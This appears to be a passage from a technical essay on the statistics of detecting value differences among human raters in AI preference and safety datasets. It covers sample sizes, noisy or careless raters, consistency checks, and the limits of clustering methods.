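The model-free test is of little use for most preference data because nearly every response is a new item. It suits comparisons between whole language models, as in HUMAINE, a leaderboard where people talk to two models at once and pick the better one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) breaks down HUMAINE votes on 15 models by ethnic group. The largest group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392, or about 13 per pair of models. With the constant set to 1, a test involving the smallest group could detect a typical difference in win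 rates of about 7 percentage points.

### Ratings, football and sushi

Rastogi and colleagues first applied their test to six tasks on a crowdsourcing site, such as judging ages from photographs. Workers either compared items or rated them one at a time. The 2,017 direct comparisons differed from the 1,671 comparisons derived from ratings, with a p-value of 0.003 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of data were alike). A developer who collected ratings in one country and comparisons in another could therefore mistake an effect of the question format for a difference in values.

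The second experiment tested whether the relative strength of European football teams changed between two seasons. With 801 and 788 matches, the test found no change (p = 0.971). The teams may still have changed, because with two matches per pair in a league of 16 teams, the test could detect only a typical shift of about 18 percentage points or more, again with the constant set to 1.

The third experiment used two surveys of sushi preferences, with 5,000 people in each. In one, everyone ranked the same ten popular types, and in the other, each person ranked ten of 100 types. The test detected differences between men and women, between people over and under 30, and between eastern and western Japan, whether people were grouped by where they lived at the time or where they had lived as children. With samples this large, even slight differences can be statistically significant, so the result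 does not show that the groups' tastes differ much.

### When the label is right only part of the time

A demographic label is usually a stand-in for values. Suppose two equal groups have values r and −r, and a label such as age matches a rater's value group with probability q. The average value of raters with the first label is then

q × r + (1 − q) × (−r) = (2q − 1) r

The measured difference is multiplied by 2q − 1, and the number of raters needed is multiplied by 1/(2q − 1)². The table shows these effects for the earlier example with r = 0.1 and 100 dimensions.

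| Label matches values | Share of the true difference that remains | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | about 4,300 |
| 90% | 80% | about 6,700 |
| 75% | 50% | about 17,000 |
| 60% | 20% | about 107,000 |
| 55% | 10% | about 430,000 |
| No label | – | at least 800,000 |

Even a label that is right only 55% of the time is better for detection than no label. But with a label that is right 60% of the time, an analyst would measure only a fifth of the true difference and might wrongly conclude that raters nearly agree.

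Real labels seem to be fairly weak indicators of raters' values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses several data sets of safety ratings. Adding demographics improved the statistical model for all but two data sets, yet reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average. In the two-group example, a label accounts for (2q − 1)² of the variance in values, so 5.25% corresponds to a label that is right about 61% of the time.

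Labels this weak do little to predict an individual's ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Demographics*) trained a language model to predict the ratings of 2,614 people across five tasks, including judging the safety of chatbot conversations. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, and giving it an identification number improved them much more. For new people, demographics added almost nothing. The earlier gains from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, which worked like an identification number.

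### Testing many groups

Developers rarely test just one group label. If they test 30 groups, each at the usual 5% significance level, and none really differs, the chance of at least one false finding is about 79%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Suppose 600 raters each receive one score, such as a measure of how strongly they favour caution, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The table shows the smallest difference between group averages that a corrected test would detect 90% of the time.

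| Groups compared | Tests | Significance level for each | Raters on each side | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 1 | 5% | 300 and 300 | 0.26 |
| Each of 30 groups with everyone else | 30 | 0.17% | 20 and 580 | 1.0 |
| Every pair of the 30 groups | 435 | 0.011% | 20 and 20 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the correction alone makes the smallest detectable difference about 1.4 times larger. Having only 20 raters in the group makes it a further 2.8 times larger, so the small group size has a bigger effect than the correction.

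Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, faced this problem with DIVE, a data set in which 637 people rated how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. The raters came from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders. Of 41 groups and combinations, twelve had a significant ratio at the 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the ratio remained significant for only three: Black raters as a whole, Black millennials and Black members of Generation Z. This correction is milder than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of making any.

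### How large demographic differences are

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. Their statistical model allowed for differences between individual raters. The table gives their results and those from DIVE in logits. The conversion assumes that the percentages in the first four rows are changes in odds, as is usual for this kind of model.

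| Study | Groups | Quality rated | Reported difference | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Men against women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 0.20 |
| Ali and colleagues | Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher | 0.25 |
| Ali and colleagues | Black against White raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 0.46 |
| Ali and colleagues | Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 0.52 |
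| Rastogi, Teh and colleagues | Women against men | Harm to oneself | 55% chance of a higher score | 0.20 |
| Rastogi, Teh and colleagues | Black against White raters | Harm to oneself | 57% chance of a higher score | 0.28 |
| Rastogi, Teh and colleagues | Generation Z against X | Harm to oneself | 50.3% chance of a higher score | 0.01 |

These differences are full separations, so the 0.20 between men and women corresponds to r = 0.1. The table is also biased towards large effects, because Ali and colleagues found significant differences in only seven of the twenty combinations of quality and demographic trait. Four of the seven had p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for twenty tests. All their prompts concerned gender, which may have widened the gap between men and women. For DIVE, however, *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that the gender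 gap stayed nearly the same after 350 sexual and gender-related images were removed.

The generational difference in DIVE is far less secure, even though the test across age groups gave a p-value below 0.01. If a quarter of the variance in scores comes from some raters being harsher than others, chance differences between two groups of about 210 raters would typically move the 50% figure by 1.4 points, while the reported difference is only 0.3 points.

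A difference in ratings may also disappear when raters compare responses instead, because a group that rates every response as slightly more harmful can still make the same choices as everyone else.

HUMAINE avoids this problem by collecting comparisons. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), of the recruitment company Prolific, analysed votes from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain on 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

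Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are closely matched. Each of the study's 22 demographic samples supplied about 2,000 comparisons, or roughly 140 per model, so each win rate is uncertain by about 4 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues reduce this noise by analysing all the samples together and pulling each group's estimates towards the overall average. Subtle disagreements about safety would be harder to find in these data, because participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when judging the overall winner.

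Some studies find agreement between groups that might be expected to differ. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario, and their choices were similar across nationality, age and gender, though the paper recommends larger and more varied samples.

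A dataset can have many ratings but few raters. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. Even if those ratings measured each person's view perfectly, a comparison of two groups of 50 would reliably detect a difference in their average views only if it were at least about 0.65 standard deviations.

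## Unstable answers and careless raters that look like disagreement

The limits so far assume that every answer reflects the rater's values plus the ordinary noise of the Bradley–Terry model. Real raters also click at random, change their minds and read the same question in different ways. These behaviors can hide a real difference in values or make one appear where none exists.

### How random answers move the limit

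With choices scored +1 for A and −1 for B, as before, a rater's average answer near an even choice is half their logit. If a share h of the answers are coin flips, the average shrinks to (1 − h) times that amount. Two groups at distance r from the common mean therefore produce the same data as two fully careful groups at distance (1 − h)r. The threshold for unlabelled groups grows as 1/r⁴, so random answers multiply the number of raters needed by

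1 / (1 − h)⁴

With known groups the factor is only 1/(1 − h)².

| Share of random answers | Factor for unlabelled groups | Factor for known groups | Smallest r in PRISM (one choice per conversation, d = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 7.7 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 16 | 4 | 0.54 |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models careless raters this way and cites earlier work that found noise rates above 20% in many preference data sets. If noise means a reversed choice, a 20% rate is equivalent to 40% of answers being random, because a random pick between two responses matches the one the rater would have chosen anyway half the time.

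The table assumes that all raters are careless equally often. If half the raters always answer at random and the other half never do, the factor for unlabelled groups is 4 instead of 16, because the careful half's answers keep their full signal. Removing the random half would lower the factor to 2.

### Tests for careless raters

A developer can look for careless raters by having an expert judge some of the same pairs. If the rater prefers A with probability p when careful, and the expert with probability q, they agree with probability

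1/2 + 2(1 − h)(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When p and q are both 60%, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. Telling the two apart with 10% error rates takes about 4,100 checks. On three of the four preference data sets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checks per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

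They propose showing some pairs to the same rater twice. In their model, the rater repeats the choice with probability

1/2 + (1 − h)(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes their answer. If careful raters never change their answers, about 22 repeated pairs are enough to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careless 20% of the time. If careful raters change 10% of their answers, it takes about 120 pairs, and if they change 32%, about 1,130.

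The test works only if the analyst knows δ, which depends on how clear the choices are. A careful rater who picks one response 55% of the time will make the same choice twice 50.5% of the time, almost the same as a rater who picks at random. Repeated comparisons can therefore reveal carelessness on pairs with an obvious winner, but on close pairs they mostly measure how weak the rater's preference is.

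### How often raters repeat their choices

Few published data sets include true repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants made the same choice 68.0% of the time when asked again after three days. The rate was 73.9% for choices first marked "much better" and 58.6% for those marked "slightly better", but with only 75 repeats, chance could explain the gap. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

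Different mixtures of noise and preference could produce a 68% rate. All the raters might be careful and choose their favourite about 80% of the time on a typical pair. At the other extreme, 40% of answers might be random and the careful ones might never change. Random answers alone could therefore multiply the number of raters needed by anywhere from 1 to 7.7.

The study then dropped the slight preferences because they were less consistent, leaving 291 of the 673 judgements in which participants had preferred one response. Dropping them makes a reward model easier to train, but it also discards the choices most sensitive to a small difference in values, as did leaving weak preferences out of HH.

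### Same values, different consistency

Raters who agree about which response is better can still differ persistently in how reliably they choose it. Suppose half the raters have the value vector 0.5*w* and the other half have 1.5*w*. On a pair where *w*·*x* is 1, the first half choose A 62% of the time and the second half 82%. Comparing disagreement between raters with disagreement within raters gives a persistent disagreement τ of 0.038, nearly four times the figure for the earlier population that was split 55/45. A test for any difference between raters would detect this one, although no two raters favour different responses on any pair.

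A weak preference with little noise can produce the same choices as a strong preference with more noise, so choices alone cannot show whether one group of raters cares more than another or makes fewer mistakes. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) show in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that when noise varies from prompt to prompt, known preference strengths can sometimes be used to separate it from the difference in reward between responses, but only with several comparisons per prompt. Most prompts in their training data have a single pair of responses.

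Carelessness and weak preferences are also hard to distinguish on close pairs. Suppose a careful rater with full weights has a logit of 0.2 for choosing A. A careful rater with half those weights would choose A about 52.5% of the time, and so would a rater with full weights who answers at random half the time. At a logit of 4, the rater with half weights would choose A 88% of the time and the half-random rater 74%, so the developer needs some easy pairs to tell them apart. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) warns of the same problem in research on attitudes to risk, where small amounts of data may not separate how often a person answers at random from the scale of their noise.

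### Testing for a difference in direction

Raters who differ only in consistency have value vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length. To test whether raters also differ in what they favour, an analyst can fit a pooled model and keep only the pairs on which it predicts an even choice. On those pairs the average value vector *w* gives *w*·*x* = 0, and so does any multiple of *w*, so raters who differ only in consistency all choose A 50% of the time. Any persistent disagreement that remains must come from raters whose vectors point in different directions.

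The threshold for unlabelled groups already assumed near-even choices, so it applies to these pairs with d − 1 in place of d. But the pooled model must be accurate. If a supposedly even pair really has an average logit of 0.1, raters at 0.5*w* and 1.5*w* have logits of 0.05 and 0.15 and look like two groups with r = 0.05.

This test misses groups with exactly opposite values. If 60% of raters have the vector *w* and 40% have −*w*, the average is 0.2*w*, and both groups choose evenly on every pair the test keeps. Finding these groups also requires checking whether some raters keep choosing the less popular response on pairs with a clear average preference.

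A model of consistency can even classify such opponents as irrational. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) gives all raters one shared reward and multiplies it by a "rationality" factor that depends on traits such as age or gender. The paper interprets a negative factor as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. If the 60% and the 40% differed by such a trait, the model could fit their choices perfectly while counting the minority's values as errors.

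Some pairs of responses are also harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that standard choice models attribute all variation in choice probabilities to differences in value, and offers a test for difficulty that allows for differences between people. Without such a test, an analyst who finds that pooled choices violate the Bradley–Terry odds rule may attribute the violation to a mixture of groups when the cause is that some pairs were harder to judge.

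Another approach divides the variation in labels by source. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced disagreement mainly to annotators' stable tendencies and to pairs of annotators who consistently agreed or clashed, rather than to ambiguous items. Clashes between pairs are better evidence that annotators' values differ in direction than a general tendency to give high or low labels is.

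### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers.

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM, with one rater's scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
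|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: a judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
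| Genuine preference, possibly not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

They propose four checks. Repeating an item later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the responses catches raters who pick by position. Asking about several items that involve the same value shows whether the rater has a coherent view.

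In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases, out of 683 candidates, where one person's ratings on similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response text. In the others, the rater may have liked one response better than another. When they also required the same model, 44 cases remained, with an average gap of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

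These 44 cases do not give a repeat rate, because the classification leaves out identical items that received similar scores. Some may not be repeats over time. PRISM's later turns show two responses from one model side by side, and one of the 44 is a reply to a request for a story about chicken and dumplings, which a participant is unlikely to have made twice. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes, but the coding rules already treated such content as a sign of a non-attitude. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values.

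PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so consistency was checked on seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 observations from 100 people. Three pairs were judged to make the same request in different words. On these, a person's two harm ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of observations and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of observations the person rated it more than 15 points lower than the other.

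Some of the variation between equivalent prompts may not be instability. The average rating differed by 14.9 points between the two reactor prompts, but by about one point or less in the other two pairs. Raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests that the researchers did not.

### What filtering removes

The paper's main result for PluriHarms uses an inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the analysis used only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, the ratio divides the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in a random sample of the same size from all their ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings are about as consistent within the theme as across all the prompts they rated.

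Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure appears to combine the effects of two opposite filters. The paper simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed 11. Together, the two counts are 18.7% of the prompts.

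A rater can have a high ratio and still give stable answers. Suppose a theme contains two severe prompts and three mild ones. One rater scores all five at 90, while another scores the severe ones at 90 and the mild ones at 10. The second rater has a much higher variance within the theme and a lower average, but might give the same scores next week. Raters like this would contribute to the −0.65 correlation the paper found between inconsistency and average harm rating, and removing them would remove a more permissive view of harm.

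Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. In the fitted model, differences between themes accounted for about half the variance and differences between raters for about 11%, which is a reason to revise particular questions before excluding raters.

Filtering by true repeats can also remove people with real but mild preferences. Suppose every rater is careful, and on a typical pair the log-odds of choosing the option they prefer are 2 for two-thirds of raters and 1 for the rest. The first group would repeat their choices 79% of the time and the second group 61%. Excluding anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 choices would remove 11% of the first group and 73% of the second, so the milder group's share of the data would fall from 33% to 13%. If that group also had different values, the filter would make the difference much harder to detect.

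Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid answers, and leave open whether it improves reward models. They suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight as a gentler option. Their cheapest check is to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and a target of 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats measure one person's consistency only to within about 10 percentage points, so they are better for estimating noise in the whole data set than for deciding whom to exclude.

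### Different readings of "helpful"

One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so they pass checks that use repeats. They also pass the test for direction, because each gives most weight to a different feature. Yet all three might agree if asked which response was most informative.

Raters who give consistent similarity ratings can still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators gave stable ratings when they saw the same pair of AI responses again after a delay, in reverse order. In the second round, they also gave the top similarity score in 15 of 16 checks with identical responses. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity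 of meaning. Annotators may have had different standards for when two responses mean the same thing.

To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and differential item functioning analysis, which matches people from two groups who answer similarly overall and identifies questions they still answer differently. A developer can also replace "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. If the disagreement then disappears, it was probably about the word, and if it remains, different values become a more likely explanation.

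Even a small change in the wording of instructions can affect how much raters agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten annotators rate 650 items under differently worded instructions and put the effect on agreement at 0.07, on a similar scale. It cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. Giving two groups differently worded instructions can therefore mislead a developer in the same way as giving them different question formats.

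### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

*Whose Gold?* uses MultiPref to compare two experts with two crowdworkers on each pair of responses. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties as a verdict, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On 246 similar items from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the benchmark's authors differed from recruited experts in their verdicts on 30.5% of items and chose the opposite winner on 8.5%.

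Noise could produce similar figures even if both pools valued the same things. If every rater in both pools chose the same favourite 80% of the time, the two pools would still pick opposite winners on 11% of the items where each pool's two raters agreed with each other. The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all MultiPref items, contrary to the data set's stated assumption that raters within a pool do not vary. A fairer test would measure whether an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two experts or two crowdworkers do.

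Averages over many items give better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points. Each of the six models appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone should typically move its win rate by no more than about 1.2 points. The 1.9-point shift corresponds to roughly 0.08 logits when the win rate is near 50%, a small difference that is detectable only because the data set records which pool each rater belongs to.

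Both pools ranked the six models in the same order. The paper estimates that shifts of this size would change at least one position 28% of the time with six models, 86% with ten and almost always with twenty. An unchanged ranking of a few models is therefore weak evidence that two groups of raters agree. Three AI judges also agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so a developer who uses such a judge may unintentionally favour the crowdworkers.

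### Preference cycles and factions

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphic-design data set and three tests of whether its rankings contain more than noise. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four AI models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion.

The first test is Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank the same items. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. The second is the average share of designers on the majority side of each pair of images, which would be about 69% if five people ranked at random. (The paper's table lists 62.5%, which is the chance of a three-to-two split.) For the designs, tau was between 0.10 and 0.22 and the majority share was between 72% and 77%, so the designers clearly shared some preferences. They agreed about as much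 as people ranking sushi or films, and less than people judging photo-style AI images.

The third test counts prompts on which majority votes form a cycle, in which most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Random rankings produce a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. Zhu and colleagues argue that factions with different tastes would raise this rate, while a weak shared taste would lower it. They found rates between 6.2% and 15.0%, four of them significantly below 21.1%, and concluded that there were no factions.

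That conclusion does not follow for two factions, which can pass all three tests as if they were a single group with a weak shared taste. Suppose five designers form two groups, and everyone within a group gives the same ranking. One group has at least three members, so its ranking wins every majority vote and there are no cycles. In a three-to-two split, four of the ten pairs of designers have a tau of 1, and the other six average 0 if the two groups' tastes are unrelated. The overall average is then 0.4, which ordinary noise could reduce to the observed level. Cycles are better at revealing three or more factions, because then no faction needs to hold a majority.

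One way to test for carelessness is to look for cycles in a single designer's choices, such as preferring image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who flips a coin for each of the six pairs among four images produces a cycle 62.5% of the time. If 10% of the 3,600 rankings in the data set came from coin flips, about 225 should contain a cycle, but Zhu and colleagues found none. That is strong evidence of care only if designers compared all six pairs. They continued "until their ranking was settled", so the software may have skipped comparisons that earlier choices had already decided, in which case no cycle could appear.

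Pairwise agreement between designers is more informative than the majority votes. In each of the two panels, one designer agreed much less with the others on most criteria, which looks more like a single outlier than two camps. Each outlier might have unusual tastes or might have been less careful. The data don't show which, because nobody ranked the same images twice. Having both outliers repeat some of their clearest choices would help, because a careless designer would often reverse them.

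## How close practical clustering methods come to the limit

The limits described so far apply to every possible method, including those too slow to use. Practical methods come close to the limit when there are two groups. With many groups, the best practical methods known can need larger differences than the limit requires. Published tests on language models mostly use groups with far larger differences than the subtle ones considered here.

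### The spectral method

A spectral method looks for the direction in which raters' values vary most. It turns the earlier test on pairs of answers into a way of sorting raters:

1. Score each answer y as before, +1 for A and −1 for B. If the average rater has clear preferences, subtract the average answer that a pooled model predicts for each pair of responses. Otherwise the method will find what the raters have in common.
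2. Take two answers from the same rater. Multiply the two scores together, then multiply the result by each combination of a feature difference from the first answer and one from the second. This gives a d × d table.
3. Average these tables over all pairs of answers from the same rater, and over all raters.
4. Find the leading direction *v* of the average table, which is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.
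5. For each rater, add up y(*v*·*x*) over all the rater's answers. Put raters with positive totals in one group and the rest in the other.

The noise in two separate answers is independent, so it averages out in step 3. Groups at r*u* and −r*u* contribute the same table because the two minus signs cancel. The table's eigenvalue along *u* is r²/4.

Even if all raters are alike, chance gives the average table a leading eigenvalue of about 2√(d / (n m(m − 1))). When there are many dimensions, a real split starts to stand out once r²/4 exceeds half that value, by a standard result about random matrices. Rearranging gives n · m(m − 1) > 16d/r⁴, which is the threshold derived earlier for any test. A developer looking for two equal groups therefore needs almost no more data with this fast method than with the best possible test.

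Just above the threshold, the estimated direction is still rough. With c times the threshold number of raters, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about 1 − 1/c. The table applies this formula to r = 0.1, 100 dimensions and twenty answers per rater.

| Raters | Cosine between found and true direction | Raters placed in the right group |
|---|---|---|
| 42,000 (the threshold) | 0 | 50% |
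| 84,000 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 210,000 | 0.89 | 58% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 59% |

More raters improve the direction, but only more answers per rater can raise the 59%.

The method depends on how many pairs of answers come from the same person. The Arena data that Aiyer and Shao cite has slightly more comparisons than Community Alignment, but if the raters within each dataset contributed equally, Arena would supply about 200,000 such pairs and Community Alignment more than seven million.

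Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, also cite an earlier proof for the harder task of placing every rater correctly. It covers two groups with normally distributed noise and at least as many dimensions as raters. In this setting, a simple method that repeatedly assigns each rater to the nearest group centre and recomputes the centres succeeds at the smallest separation that allows perfect assignment. With 1,000 raters and 1,000 dimensions, each group must be about 1.9 noise units from the mean, so this result concerns large differences.

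### Expectation–maximization

Expectation–maximization (EM) starts with a rough estimate of each group's value vector and population share. It then alternates between estimating which raters belong to each group and estimating what each group values.

In the E-step, EM calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each group. It multiplies the group's share of the population by the probability that a member would give that rater's answers, then divides by the total over all groups. In the 55/45 population, a rater who makes 12 cautious choices out of 20 has a 69% chance of belonging to the cautious group. In the M-step, EM refits each group's value vector to everyone's answers, weighted by these probabilities, and sets the group's share to the average probability of membership across raters. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

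When groups overlap heavily, the probabilities stay close to 50% and each round changes little. For two equal groups measured on a line, with r in noise units and unlimited raters, EM takes about 3/r² rounds to move its estimate from 10% to 90% of the true distance, or about 300 rounds at r = 0.1. Twenty answers per rater cut the noise to 0.45 logits, so a difference of r = 0.1 logits (0.22 noise units) takes about 60 rounds. Five rounds would move the estimate only from 10% to 13% of the true distance. An analyst who stops early could mistake this slow progress for evidence that the groups barely differ.

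A bad start can prevent EM from separating the groups. If both groups start with the same value vector, every rater has the same membership probabilities, so the M-step fits the same vector to both groups at every iteration. With more than two groups, EM can also settle on a poor solution in which two fitted groups split one real group while a third combines two real ones.

EM converges slowly from a random start, because in 100 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the true one. When there are two equal groups and EM starts near zero, its early rounds do little more than search for the direction of greatest variance. Starting EM from the spectral method's answer skips those rounds.

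### When there are many groups

With no limit on computing time, an analyst could try every way of dividing the raters into K groups and keep the one with the tightest groups, which is called exact K-means. But just 100 raters can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Computer scientists usually call a method practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data.

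Even and colleagues compare the two kinds of method when there are at least as many dimensions as raters. The table gives their thresholds for the squared separation between groups of similar size, measured in noise units and ignoring constants. "Clustering" here means assigning raters to groups more accurately than random guessing would.

| Squared separation | Clustering |
|---|---|
| Below √(dK log K / n) | Impossible for any method |
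| From there up to roughly the smaller of √(dK²/n) and √d | Possible with exact K-means, but with no known practical method |
| Above the smaller of √(dK²/n) and √(d log n) | Possible with practical methods |

In the range where √(dK²/n) is the limit, practical methods need about K / log K times as many raters as exact K-means. That is about 4 times as many for ten groups and 22 times as many for a hundred.

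The evidence that the middle region is hard comes from low-degree polynomials. These are sums of products of data entries, with a limited number of entries in each product, usually about log n. They can approximate many practical methods, including spectral ones. Even and colleagues prove that in the middle region, for groups with randomly placed centres, no such polynomial can estimate whether two raters share a group with much better accuracy than always guessing the base rate of 1/K. The proof does not cover algorithms that these polynomials cannot approximate.

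*Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) extends the result to data with fewer dimensions (d) than raters (n), as long as d is at least (log n)⁵. Taken literally, that condition allows at most 43 raters for 768 features. The theorem shows how difficulty grows in very large problems, but it can't be used to calculate numbers for a real preference data set.

#### Groups without a leading direction

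Suppose raters fall into four equal groups, one more cautious than average, one less cautious, one warmer and one less warm, all by the same amount r. The variance of raters' values is then r²/2 in every direction on the caution–warmth plane. If these are the only two features, the average table shows that raters differ but has no leading direction. The groups' layout first appears in the fourth moment, which is r⁴/2 along the caution axis and r⁴/4 halfway between the axes. By the earlier rule for exponents, finding the layout takes on the order of 1/r⁸ raters.

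In *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension* (February 2026), Carpentier and Verzelen study the same arrangement with K pairs of opposite groups. They prove that when d is at least K, low-degree polynomials fail if the squared separation is much smaller than both K/n^(1/4) and √K. When K/n^(1/4) is the smaller of the two, practical methods would need on the order of K⁴ raters divided by the eighth power of the separation. They also give a new method that reaches this rate for this arrangement when d equals K. They conjecture that practical methods can match the combined lower bounds for every arrangement with d at least K.

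#### Yes/no answers

In October, Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) turned to yes/no data in *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*. Every rater answers the same d questions, and each group has its own probability of answering yes to each question. The paper uses an error-correcting code to build 2K groups, where K is (d + 1)^t for a whole number t. The groups' combined answers match fair coin tosses in every moment up to order 2t + 1. With t = 2, for example, any five answers from a rater look random to someone who does not know the groups, and evidence of the groups first appears in combinations of six.

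For these groups, low-degree polynomials need at least about K²d^(3/2) raters, ignoring logarithms, even when the separation is a power of log n. The best earlier lower bound was dK². A simple calculation suggests that checking the six-answer clues one at a time would take √d times more raters than the new bound. No one knows yet whether a better method can close that gap.

The construction is far larger than any preference data set. The result is new mainly for t of 2 or more, and the smallest such case in which the paper guarantees well-separated groups has 1,023 questions and about two million groups. In practice, the result means that an analyst who checks only pairs of answers can miss some kinds of group structure completely.

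The table separates what these papers prove from what remains a conjecture.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomials fail in the regions described | Proved, for specific families of groups |
| Every polynomial-time algorithm fails there | Conjecture |
| Practical methods can match the combined lower bounds whenever d is at least K | Conjecture, proved for one family with d = K |
| Failure of low-degree polynomials generally implies failure of all polynomial-time algorithms | Disproved in its standard form |

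The last row refers to the low-degree conjecture, which was the main reason to extend these results to all algorithms. Carpentier and Verzelen note that the conjecture has been disproved but still regard low-degree bounds as some of the strongest evidence, because low-degree polynomials match the best known practical methods on many problems.

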